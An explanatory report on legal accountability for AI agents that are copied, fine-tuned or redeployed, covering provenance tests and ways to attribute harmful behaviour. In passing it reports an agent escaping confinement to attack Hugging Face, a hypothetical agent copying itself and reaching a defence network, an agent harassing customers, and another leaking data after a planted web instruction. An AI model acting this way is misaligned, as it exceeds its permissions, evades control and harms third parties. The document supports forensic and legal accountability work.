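# Assigning legal accountability for AI agents that are copied, fine-tuned or redeployed

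## What happens to responsibility when an AI agent is copied or changed

An AI agent is a system that uses an artificial intelligence model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, writing software or buying goods, without a person approving each step. Legal accountability for AI agents concerns which people or companies must answer for the harm an agent does, including who must pay the victim and who must stop the agent from doing it again. Accountability is hard to assign even when one company builds and runs the agent. It is harder when several companies are involved, because anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it in seconds, train it further or use it somewhere else. One company may run the copy that places a fraudulent order, after a second company altered the agent and a third trained the underlying model. Disputes over harm by agents have already reached the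 courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The model's weights are the numbers that this training produces. They determine how the model responds to any input, and they are stored in files that anyone who holds them can copy. An agent adds instructions, memory, tools and permissions to the weights. Instructions are the operator's standing description of the agent's job and the requests that users type. Memory is the agent's record of its earlier work. Tools are connections to other software, such as a browser or a supplier's ordering system. Permissions set what the agent may do with those tools, such as how much it may spend.

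An agent that buys supplies for a factory, for example, has several layers. The weights let it read a catalogue and draft an order, the instructions name the factory and the goods it needs, the memory holds last month's prices, a tool submits the order, and a permission caps the amount. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) trace an agent's goals to all of these layers, from the first training run to the accumulated memories, and observe that no human fully controls or sees the whole mixture. A court may therefore find the cause of a harmful act in any layer, and different companies may have supplied different layers.

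### What copying, forking, fine-tuning and redeployment change

A copy is a duplicate, stored or running, of an agent or its weights. It starts out identical to the original. If the copies then keep separate memories, they begin to differ, because each one deals with different customers and records different events. A human need not make the copy. Blycha and colleagues define AI agents broadly enough to include an agent that another agent creates, even by duplicating itself.

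A fork is a copy that someone then develops separately. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further, usually on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular task. Redeployment means using the same model in a new setting, with new instructions, tools, permissions or users. A descendant is any model or agent made from an earlier one by copying, forking or further training.

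| What someone does | Weights | Instructions, memory, tools, permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole agent | Identical | Identical at first; memories can diverge in use |
| Copies only the weights | Identical | Left behind; the new holder supplies its own |
| Forks | Identical at the split, then open to change | Open to change from the split onwards |
| Fine-tunes | Changed | May stay the same, though the modifier often replaces them |
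| Redeploys | Identical | At least some are new, or the users are |

Developers can also alter a model in other ways. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes adapters, which are small trainable modules attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Merging combines several models into one. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, descends from both a Google vision model and one of the Qwen language models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so it has two original developers before anyone modifies it further.

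Whether two copied or modified AI agents count as "the same AI" depends on why someone is asking. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes models with identical weights, models that only descend from the same original training run, and agents that share a memory. It predicts that hidden bad goals will correlate more strongly among models with a common training history. If so, a court that finds a fault in one copy's weights has good reason to suspect all the other copies, but very little reason if the fault is in that copy's private memory.

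### How often people alter and republish models

Copying and changing are ordinary practice for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, listed 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. By July it held about 2.9 million model repositories, each the set of files for one model, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) in *modelDNA*.

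People build on Qwen more than on any other model family. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By August, the site's count was 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day during the first seven months of the year, according to a passage of the August report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own total, given in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), exceeds 300,000, presumably because it includes other platforms.

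Researchers arrange these relationships as family trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the root as a model before any fine-tuning, each fine-tuned model as the child of the one it started from, and every model on the path back to the root as an ancestor. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such trees across 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of these were only quantized versions, and two of the five fine-tuned ones had children of their own. Some lineages in the dataset reached nearly 40 generations.

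The terms and warnings that a developer attaches to its model tend to weaken along these lineages. Laufer and colleagues looked at about 320,000 parent–child pairs and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them, usually a looser one. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which also prohibits certain uses. When that licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Model cards, which describe a model's uses and risks, were on average about half as long for children as for their parents.

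The number of derivatives is a rough guide to legal exposure. It can overstate exposure because many derivatives change little, and about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 total downloads. It can also understate exposure. In an earlier measurement cited by Bin Adil and Aamir, over 60% of models on Hugging Face named no parent, and companies that alter a model and run it privately are not counted. The modifiers are not always companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent and unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. A victim who identifies the modifier may therefore find a hobbyist who cannot pay damages.

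### The kinds of liability

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Negligence is the most general kind. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so cause harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm it would have prevented. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability does not excuse a company, because negligence requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. The older precedents they cite for this rule concern ordinary accidents, so a court would still need to be persuaded that it applies to AI agents.

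Under strict liability, a defendant must pay even if it took reasonable care. The victim must still prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether deployers should bear strict liability for their agents, and they worry that companies would avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it.

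Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products. In many legal systems this liability is largely strict, so the victim must prove the defect but not carelessness. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court judging whether a product is defective also considers its ability to keep learning after sale. These rules assume that the manufacturer can be identified, which becomes doubtful once a second company has retrained the product.

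The law on liability for agents uses "agent" in an older sense, for a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. In a 1995 California case collected by Arbel and colleagues, a hospital was not liable under this rule for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault fell outside the scope of the job. Separately, a principal is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the people who act for it. An AI system is not a person in current law, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. Companies have nonetheless had little success in blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

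Limited liability, by contrast, protects a company's owners. The company is a legal person with its own debts, and its owners ordinarily lose no more than they invested. A company with few assets can therefore owe a victim millions while its owners keep the rest of their wealth.

### Thin and thick identification

All of these rules need a defendant whom a court can find and hold to its judgment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call this quality addressability. A person has one body, a name and identity documents, and a company has an entry in a register, a headquarters and someone designated to receive legal papers. An AI agent has no ready equivalent. Arbel and colleagues note that even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world, and an operator can start a thousand copies or delete them all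 without leaving a public trace.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. The comparison helps with agents that have no identifiable owner. It works less well for copied agents, because a ship is in one place at a time, while seizing one copy of an agent leaves the others running.

Arbel and colleagues divide the identification problem in two. One part, thin identification, ties an agent's act to a responsible human, much as banking rules require a bank to know who controls an account. They illustrate the difficulty with an invented story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an agent improve the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-weight models. Three months later federal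 investigators arrive, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Blycha and colleagues explain that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

Thick identification distinguishes AI agents from one another as actors with their own goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty, who are so alike that Anna gets blamed for everything. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, only punishing both will work. Likewise, sanctioning one copy of an agent achieves nothing if the other copies keep pursuing the same goal.

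Scholars disagree about whether the law needs thick identification. Jack Balkin holds that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that an employer cannot foresee or watch everything an employee does, which is why the law also punishes the employee, and that the same will be true of agents. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. Their reply depends on agents responding to legal penalties much as employees do. They note that agents already change their plans when costs change, but this doesn't show that the threat of damages would deter an agent at work. For a victim who wants compensation now, thin identification matters most, since the money belongs to people and companies. Thick identification matters more for preventing a repeat, because someone has to decide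 which copies to stop.

### The case of Aster, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood

In a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties, Aster releases an open-weight model trained with 3×10^24 arithmetic operations, a standard measure of the computing used to train a model. Birch fine-tunes it into a purchasing agent using 2×10^23 operations, about one fifteenth as many. Cedar runs 400 copies of the agent for customers, and one copy places fraudulent orders that cost a victim $6 million. Cedar's only asset is this business, worth $1 million, which it sells to Dogwood for $200,000 before dissolving. Aster and Birch are solvent.

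Aster is the original developer, Birch the modifier and Cedar the deployer. Even before the sale, Cedar could have paid at most a sixth of the loss. The sale left Cedar with only $200,000 in cash, a thirtieth of the loss, and gave Dogwood a business worth five times what it paid. Limited liability ordinarily protects Cedar's owners. The victim therefore has reason to seek compensation from Aster and Birch, which can pay but did not run the copy, and from Dogwood, which now has the business but did not run it when the orders went out.

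No kind of liability gives the victim an easy claim. A negligence claim against Birch would depend on how it trained and tested the agent, and one against Cedar on the spending limits and checks it set. Product liability might spare the victim from proving carelessness, but in many legal systems it chiefly covers injury and property damage, and this loss is purely financial. The rules on liability for one's agents apply most directly to Cedar, but it no longer exists.

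A court, and behind it a regulator or legislature, would have to answer these questions in order:

1. Which of the 400 copies placed the orders, who was responsible for running it, and from which models does it descend?
2. Was the tendency to place fraudulent orders already in Aster's model, or did it come from Birch's fine-tuning or from the instructions, tools and permissions that Cedar gave the copy?
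3. Did Birch change the model so much that the law should treat Birch as the maker of a new product?
4. How should Aster, Birch, Cedar and the customer who was using the copy divide the $6 million, and may the victim collect all of it from whichever of them can pay?
5. Did Dogwood take on Cedar's debt to the victim when it bought the business?
6. Did Cedar sell at a fifth of the value and dissolve in order to escape that debt, and if so, can a court undo the sale or reach the owners?
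7. What order would stop the same behaviour in the other 399 copies and in any descendants that someone makes from them?
8. What should the law require before anyone runs the first copy, so that the next victim finds a defendant who can be sued and can pay?

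## Tracing a harmful act to an agent and the agent to its origins

Before a court can consider fault or payment, someone has to establish which copy acted, who had authority over it and which models it came from. In the purchasing case, several parties hold the evidence. The victim has the fraudulent orders. If anyone kept the agents' records, it was Cedar, and Dogwood may have received them with the business. Birch knows which model it fine-tuned. If Cedar rented its computers, the company that owns them knows who paid.

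### Working backwards from the harm

An investigator starts with the harmful act and works back towards the people behind it:

1. Preserve the records. Operators routinely delete old logs and stopped copies, so the victim should quickly ask a court to order Dogwood, the hosting company and Cedar's customers to keep theirs.
2. Match the act to a copy. The orders carry times, account names and perhaps credentials, which the investigator compares with the activity of the 400 copies.
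3. Establish authority. Contracts, account settings and the copy's instructions show which customer it worked for, who set its spending limit and who could have stopped it.
4. Identify the model. The investigator computes a hash of the weight files that the copy ran, which is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compares it with the hash of Birch's files.
5. Trace the model's ancestors through Birch's training records and, if these are missing or in doubt, through statistical tests.

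Matching hashes show that Cedar ran Birch's files. Different hashes prove little, since merely storing the weights at lower precision changes the code.

All 400 copies have the same weights, so only records of what each copy did, not an examination of the model, can reveal which one placed the orders. Arbel and colleagues point out that failing to tell AIs apart can lead people to attribute one AI's act to another AI's principal. Each copy here served a particular customer, so a mistake could leave a customer whose copy did nothing wrong facing a $6 million claim.

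### Evidence about the act

An action log is a record of what an agent did. A useful entry gives the time, the copy of the agent, the model version, the input, the tool used and the result. With such entries, an investigator can match an order number in the victim's files to one copy and read the instruction that came just before the order.

The operator usually writes and stores the logs, and may also be the defendant. Tampering is easier to detect if the operator sends each entry to an outside company as the agent acts, or includes in each entry a hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Neither precaution helps if the operator never recorded the act. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than a log. In the home-network story that Arbel and colleagues tell, the householder asks Claude to investigate, so the only account of events comes from one of the suspects.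 The logs of the neighbouring networks would be a better source.

A signed credential is a digital token that an agent presents to show it may use a service. The issuer signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. Blycha and colleagues list the main technical standards: OAuth 2.1 and SPIFFE authenticate software, the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent carries messages between agents. Companies use products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID to manage the identities of their own agents.

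A valid credential on the fraudulent orders would be strong evidence of which account placed them, but poor evidence of which copy did if Cedar gave all 400 the same key. Someone who copies an agent's files may copy its keys too. An operator who wants to tell copies apart therefore has to issue a separate key to each one and store it outside the files. Even then, as Blycha and colleagues stress, the credential doesn't show whether the person who granted the authority had the right to grant it. Establishing that requires contracts and company records.

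An agent identifier is a lasting name or number that lets others look up an agent and its operator. Arbel and colleagues count *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 proposal by Chan and others, among the approaches that could solve the thin identification problem but leave the thick one open. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to give an agent an address. A trusted authority could register it, or the agent could have a cryptographic address, which only the holder of a matching secret key can use. The cryptographic version appeals to them because it works even if an agent has no human owner, but this is a drawback for a victim seeking money. The address shows that the same key was behind two acts, and it leads to a person only if some register links the key to that person. The digital certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps would supply that link by requiring a human owner.

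Hosting companies hold evidence that the operator cannot easily change. A company that rents out computers normally knows the account holder, the method of payment, and when each machine started and stopped. Investigators can check Cedar's logs against these records, but the records rarely show what the agent's instructions were. The account holder may also be a shell company, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model at home, which leaves no rental records. Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a datacentre, and those copies would leave no rental records either.

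An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what a victim can and cannot learn from its own records. Willison (2026) sets out the sequence in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company had worked out what sort of software was running the agent, but not which model the agent used. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent had escaped from confinement during a security test. According to Blycha and colleagues, the suit that California filed against OpenAI in November covers this incident. Here the operator publicly identified the model. A fraudster would not have volunteered that information, and a dissolved company such as Cedar has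 nobody left to provide it.

### Testing a model's ancestry

A developer can prepare for cases where the records are gone, or where Birch denies having made the agent, by planting a fingerprint, a hidden signal in a model's weights or behaviour, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) note in *Stemma* that the developer has to plant the fingerprint before release and that it identifies only the models that carry it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) write in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that planting one may make the model perform worse and that ordinary customisation can weaken the signal. If Aster planted no fingerprint, or Birch's training erased it, investigators need tests that work on unmarked models.

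Nikolić and colleagues designed a test of whether one model descends from another that needs only the ability to send the suspect model prompts. They give the suspect and a possible parent the same random prompts, up to 3,000 of them, and calculate how often both produce the same next token (a word or fragment of a word). No fixed rate of agreement proves descent, because models trained on similar text often agree by coincidence. The researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that it does not descend from. They infer descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

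The test was tried on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 100 descendants of 10 base models and the other with 383 descendants of 57 smaller ones. It found 80–90% of the real descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. With only four controls, picked at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the more varied second one. A lawyer who faces such a match should first ask which controls the expert used. Sending more prompts helped the test find more descendants, but it did not fix the false matches, because it also made the test sensitive to faint resemblances between models that had no common ancestor.

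*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same test on a new set of 176 models, made up of 16 base models and their 160 descendants. The test found 146 of the descendants. It reported one false match among 2,400 pairings of a descendant with an unrelated base model.

That result depends on conditions that a real investigation may not meet. Zhang and colleagues compared 56 models in 770 pairs, 98 of them related. They prompted many of the possible parents with plain text and the suspected descendants through a chat format, as a member of the public would. At a threshold that falsely matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of the related ones. When Zhang and colleagues prompted every model with plain text, that test separated related from unrelated pairs slightly better overall than their own method.

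Their own method, Stemma, tests models with multiple-choice questions. From a pool of 3,000, it selects 40 on which the parent model confidently gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, while an unrelated model seldom does. Scholars use similar reasoning when they look for inherited variants to work out which manuscript was copied from which. Two good models will share many correct answers, so a shared unusual mistake is better evidence of descent. At the 1% threshold, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs under mixed prompt formats. It found 93.5% in a further experiment that varied instructions, role-play, document retrieval and other settings. This robustness matters for redeployed agents, because Cedar could have rewritten every instruction without changing the weights.

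**Comparing weights.** Investigators who have both models' weights can use stronger tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a test based on the random numbers from which training starts, whose traces survive later fine-tuning. A model's internal units have no natural order, so anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, and get a model that behaves identically. If a suspect model's weights line up with the original much better than with shuffled versions of the original, the two models almost certainly began training from the same random numbers.

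The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 models that share one design and detected all 69 related pairs. The test still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in its original training. Birch's fine-tuning used about 7% as much computing as Aster's training, so by that rough comparison Birch's model should remain easy to trace. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

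Someone can defeat this version of the test by deliberately shuffling a model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which first matches the units of the two models by how they respond to the same text. It gives no exact guarantee about false matches, but it clearly separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch.

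| Test | Access to the suspect | Related models found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Prompts and replies | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Same test, run by Li and colleagues | Prompts and replies | 146 of 160 | 1 in 2,400 unrelated pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues (Stemma) | Prompts and replies | 87.8% of 98 pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs, by choice of threshold |
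| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 69 of 69 pairs | Set in advance by the tester, for the basic version |

**Finding out which model came first.** All these tests can show that two models are related, but either model may derive from the other, or both from a third. If Birch argues that some other company fine-tuned Aster's model and sold the result to Cedar, a match with Aster's model is as consistent with Birch's account as with the victim's. If Cedar's agent has exactly Birch's weights, a matching hash is enough to identify it as Birch's model. If someone changed the weights again afterwards, the court needs to know whether the agent derives from Birch's model or whether both derive separately from Aster's.

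*Witness Overlap* addresses this with a third model from the same family. Li and colleagues treat each model as a point in space and fine-tuning as a move from one point to another. They measured how similar the directions from one model to two others were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same. The average was 0.02 from a parent to two separately trained children, but the directions from one child to the parent and the other child were much more similar, averaging 0.55. Given a parent and its child, the method picked the parent correctly in 95.3% of trials. It did worse at telling a parent–child pair from two siblings, with an accuracy of 82.4% when both types of pair count equally. Birch's defence would depend on that distinction, which the method would get wrong about one time in six.

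### What a match proves

How much a match proves depends on both the test's rate of false matches and how likely descent was before the test. A match on a test with a 1% rate of false matches therefore does not necessarily mean a 99% chance of descent.

Suppose a regulator wants to warn everyone running an agent descended from Birch's. It checks 10,000 agents, 20 of which are descendants, using a test that finds 90% of descendants and wrongly matches 1% of other agents, which is close to Stemma's results. The test finds 18 of the 20 descendants but also matches about 100 of the 9,980 unrelated agents, so only about 15% of the roughly 118 matches are correct.

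The general rule is:

odds of descent after a match = odds before × (share of descendants matched ÷ share of unrelated models matched)

The odds before the test are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The match multiplies them by 90, which gives odds of 90 to 499, or a probability of about 15%.

The rate of false matches matters most in such a search. Li and colleagues observed one false match in 2,400. At that rate, about four false matches would accompany the 18 real ones, and a match would be right about 81% of the time. But an estimate based on a single error is imprecise. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.2%, which would mean 20 false matches for 18 real ones. A match found this way might then fall short of the usual civil standard of proof, that a fact is more likely true than not.

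A match is much more conclusive if other evidence already points to one model. Suppose an invoice and an email make it 50% likely that Cedar's agent came from Birch. A match on the 1% test raises the probability to about 99%. A failure to match lowers it only to about 9%, because the test misses a tenth of real descendants. So a court can give a match great weight when it confirms a lead from the records. A match from a mass search is a reason to ask for records, but it is too weak to support a judgment by itself.

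Two models that learned from the same text can falsely match on an output test, and repeating the test with new prompts will not remove the false match. A test of the models' weights is a better second check. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and their tests classified the pair as unrelated. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

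The researchers took their correct answers from public documentation, so all these error rates measure only how well the tests find descendants whose makers admit the relationship. A company that hides its model's origin may also disguise the model. Nikolić and colleagues did not study deliberate evasion, and neither did Zhang and colleagues, who note that a provider could retrain a model on the public question set that Stemma draws from.

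### How tracing fails

**The copy has been deleted.** Investigators can no longer question or test a deleted copy, like the small models in the home-network story, though other services may still hold records of what it did. With an open-weight model the loss is partial, because the weights survive elsewhere. If Cedar deleted the copy that placed the orders, investigators could still learn its weights from the other 399. They would lose its memory and its particular instructions, and with them much of the evidence about whether the fault was inherited or added.

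**The name is false.** In the same story, the agent that nobody claims calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Any agent can present any name, since an unsigned name is only text. The typical sign of an impostor is a precise identifier that the supposed maker cannot find in its records. A company that receives instructions from such an agent should ask for a signed credential. If the agent is still running, an output test can check whether it at least runs on the model it claims.

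Models from several companies (Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and Alexa) contribute to the householder's new connection, as does MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service. Each component's role has an innocent explanation. MeshBoost's defence is that its AIs only pass on what users supply, and the larger systems, according to their own reports, stayed within the householder's settings. The result is a set of plausible partial records, with no record of the decision itself. Operators can prevent this by giving each task a single reference number and requiring every service that handles the task to log that number.

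An output test on an agent that uses several models measures only the model that answered. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) is better suited to cases with several sources, because it returns a set of candidate models and a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains all the true ones. A victim can use that set to decide whose records to demand, though it does not identify the wrongdoer. If someone has built a single model from parts of others, the more robust test by Zhu and colleagues can compare the parts separately. They found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares only some of its components with a Mistral model.

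Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, can copy behaviour without copying weights. A distilled model is therefore not a descendant in the way that a fork or a fine-tuned model is. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its source, while Zhang and colleagues count it as related. Two honest experts could therefore run sound tests on the same pair of models and give a court opposite answers. The judge should first decide whether the legal rule requires shared weights or learned behaviour, and then ask for a test that detects it.

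### Whether to make identification compulsory

Most of these failures would be rarer if the law required every agent to carry an identifier and every operator to keep logs. But this would also expose a great deal of innocent activity, since an agent's log can contain a household's medical questions or a factory's prices. A central register of who runs which agent would tempt hackers and governments. The rule would also apply to hobbyists who run agents for their own use, while fraudsters would ignore it.

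How much privacy is lost depends largely on design. A passer-by can note a car's number plate, but only the authorities can look up the owner. An agent's identifier could work the same way, revealing nothing by itself, and the registrar would disclose the operator's name on a court's order. Operators could keep their own logs and deposit only the hashes with an outside company, which could then prove tampering without reading the contents. Criminals could still clone another agent's identifier, as they clone plates, so each act would also need a signature.

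Registration and storage account for most of the financial cost, because the ancestry tests are cheap to run. Zhang and colleagues needed about four and a half minutes of computing to prepare a set of questions for one parent model and 38 seconds to check a suspect. At that speed, the regulator's search through 10,000 agents would take one machine about four and a half days. Following up a hundred false matches would take far more staff time and cause more trouble for the companies concerned.

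The case for compulsory identifiers is strongest for agents that can spend money, sign contracts or enter other people's computer systems, because they can injure strangers who have no contract or account through which to find the operator. Strangers have much less reason to trace an agent that only drafts text for its own user. Cedar's purchasing agents clearly belong in the first group. A signed identifier on the fraudulent orders would have let the victim trace them to Cedar, and to the right customer, within hours. It would not have shown whether Birch's agent came from Aster's model unless the register also recorded each agent's base model, and that entry would be only as reliable as the company that filed it.

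## Testing whether the harmful behaviour was inherited or added

Once investigators have traced the orders to one copy and identified its ancestors, a court needs to know where the tendency to place such orders came from. If Aster's model already had it, every descendant of that model is suspect and the victim has a reason to sue Aster. If Birch's fine-tuning produced it, only agents built on Birch's version are suspect. If it came from the instructions and permissions that Cedar supplied, other companies can probably keep using the same weights.

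*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a company modifying a model can make it riskier by adding capability or by weakening the original developer's safeguards, and that either can happen by accident. Deployment also creates risks. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose job is to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassing customers. Another agent reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts leaking data. In such cases the trigger is something the agent encountered during deployment, so a tester has to replay the pages and messages in the log as well as the operator's instructions.

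### The comparison test

The ancestry tests in the previous section show that one model descends from another, but not which behaviours it inherited. To find out, an expert can run both models on the same tasks, each with and without the deployer's instructions and permissions, and count how often each combination produces the harmful behaviour. One replay of the incident proves little because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can handle a task honestly nine times and cheat on the tenth.

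In the purchasing case, the expert needs Aster's weights, Birch's weights and the settings of the copy that placed the orders. The expert builds an imitation of the supplier's ordering system, so that no real orders go out, and writes tasks modelled on the log entries from just before the fraud. Aster's model cannot order anything without an ordering tool, so the test "without Cedar's deployment" must use a plain substitute with the same tool, a one-sentence job description and a standard spending limit. The expert should define a fraudulent order before the first run, and whoever scores the results should not know which version produced them.

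Suppose the test gives these numbers of fraudulent runs per 1,000:

| | Plain substitute settings | Cedar's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Aster's model | 2 | 12 |
| Birch's fine-tuned model | 40 | 100 |

These rates apply only to the test tasks. If each of Cedar's 400 copies had been given one such task, about 40 would have committed fraud, yet the victim knows of only one fraud. Either the copies commit fraud far more often on the test tasks than in their usual work, or other frauds remain undiscovered. Investigators should be able to tell which from Cedar's logs.

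Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used two controls that a court's expert could copy. They fine-tuned a second version of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, which separates the effect of the particular training data from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They also measured whether fine-tuning had made the model less competent. A less competent agent may order the wrong goods without any tendency to defraud, and a careless scorer could count its mistakes as fraud.

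### Why the order changes the answer

Birch fine-tuned the model before Cedar deployed it. Counted in that order, fine-tuning added 38 to the rate, raising it from 2 to 40, and deployment added 60, raising it from 40 to 100. An expert for Cedar would count deployment first. Putting Aster's model into Cedar's settings raises the rate only from 2 to 12, so deployment adds 10 and fine-tuning then adds 88.

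| Order | Added by fine-tuning | Added by deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning first (order of time) | 38 | 60 |
| Deployment first | 88 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 63 | 35 |

All three rows add up to 98, the whole increase over Aster's 2 harmful runs per 1,000. Fine-tuning alone adds 38 and deployment alone adds 10. The other 50 appear only when Birch's weights and Cedar's settings are combined, and the rows differ in how they divide these 50 between the two changes. The change the expert adds second is assigned all 50, while the average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, assigns 25 to each.

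One argument for time order is that Birch's model already misbehaved in 40 runs per 1,000 before Cedar received it, and Cedar chose its settings for a finished product that it could have tested. But time order favours the maker of a product that becomes dangerous mainly in use, because every harmful run that first appears on deployment counts against the customer. Averaging avoids this, although nobody can derive the averaging rule from the experiment.

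The average also depends on how the expert groups the changes. Suppose the expert treats Cedar's instructions and Cedar's permissions as two separate changes, and finds that the extra 50 appear only when both are combined with Birch's fine-tuning. Averaging over every order then splits the 50 three ways. Birch's part falls from 63 to about 55 and Cedar's rises from 35 to about 43, though neither company has acted differently.

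With 1,000 runs of each combination, the averages of 63 and 35 each have a margin of error of about 12 either way. A million runs would remove nearly all of that margin, but the parties would still disagree about the 50. To assign them, a court needs a reason from outside the experiment, such as which company could have prevented the combination more cheaply.

Researchers have measured interactions at least this strong in real models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of one part insecure computer code to four parts ordinary helpful chat. They then asked it open-ended questions, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful, such as violent advice. When they added a standing instruction to format each answer as a piece of code, the rate rose to 22.3%. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning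 gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction. If responsibility were assigned in the order the changes were made, nearly the whole effect would be attributed to whoever wrote the formatting instruction, even though it was harmless without the fine-tuning.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that two batches of training data together produced a behaviour that neither produced alone. They instructed one version of the Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained only on those lists never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training on the ordinary lists alone did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the first batch gives the model no way to separate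 the number task from the name Michael, and that the ordinary lists make this possible because they contain the task without the name.

The researchers repeated the experiment with harmful behaviour, using training examples of cheating on a grading test, each paired with an instruction that invited it. Training on these examples alone had little effect. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any training. When such examples made up a fifth of an otherwise clean set of the same size, the rate reached 15.7%. The models were small and the data was built for the experiment, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial models. Still, a supplier who tests a batch of data by itself and finds nothing wrong has not established that it is harmless when mixed with other data.

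### From a share of causation to a share of fault

In the German experiment, averaging would attribute 36 of the 72 percentage points to the ordinary number lists. Nothing was wrong with those lists, and a company that had supplied them would not have been careless. A share of causation measures how much an outcome depends on a contribution, but fault depends on whether the contributor took reasonable care.

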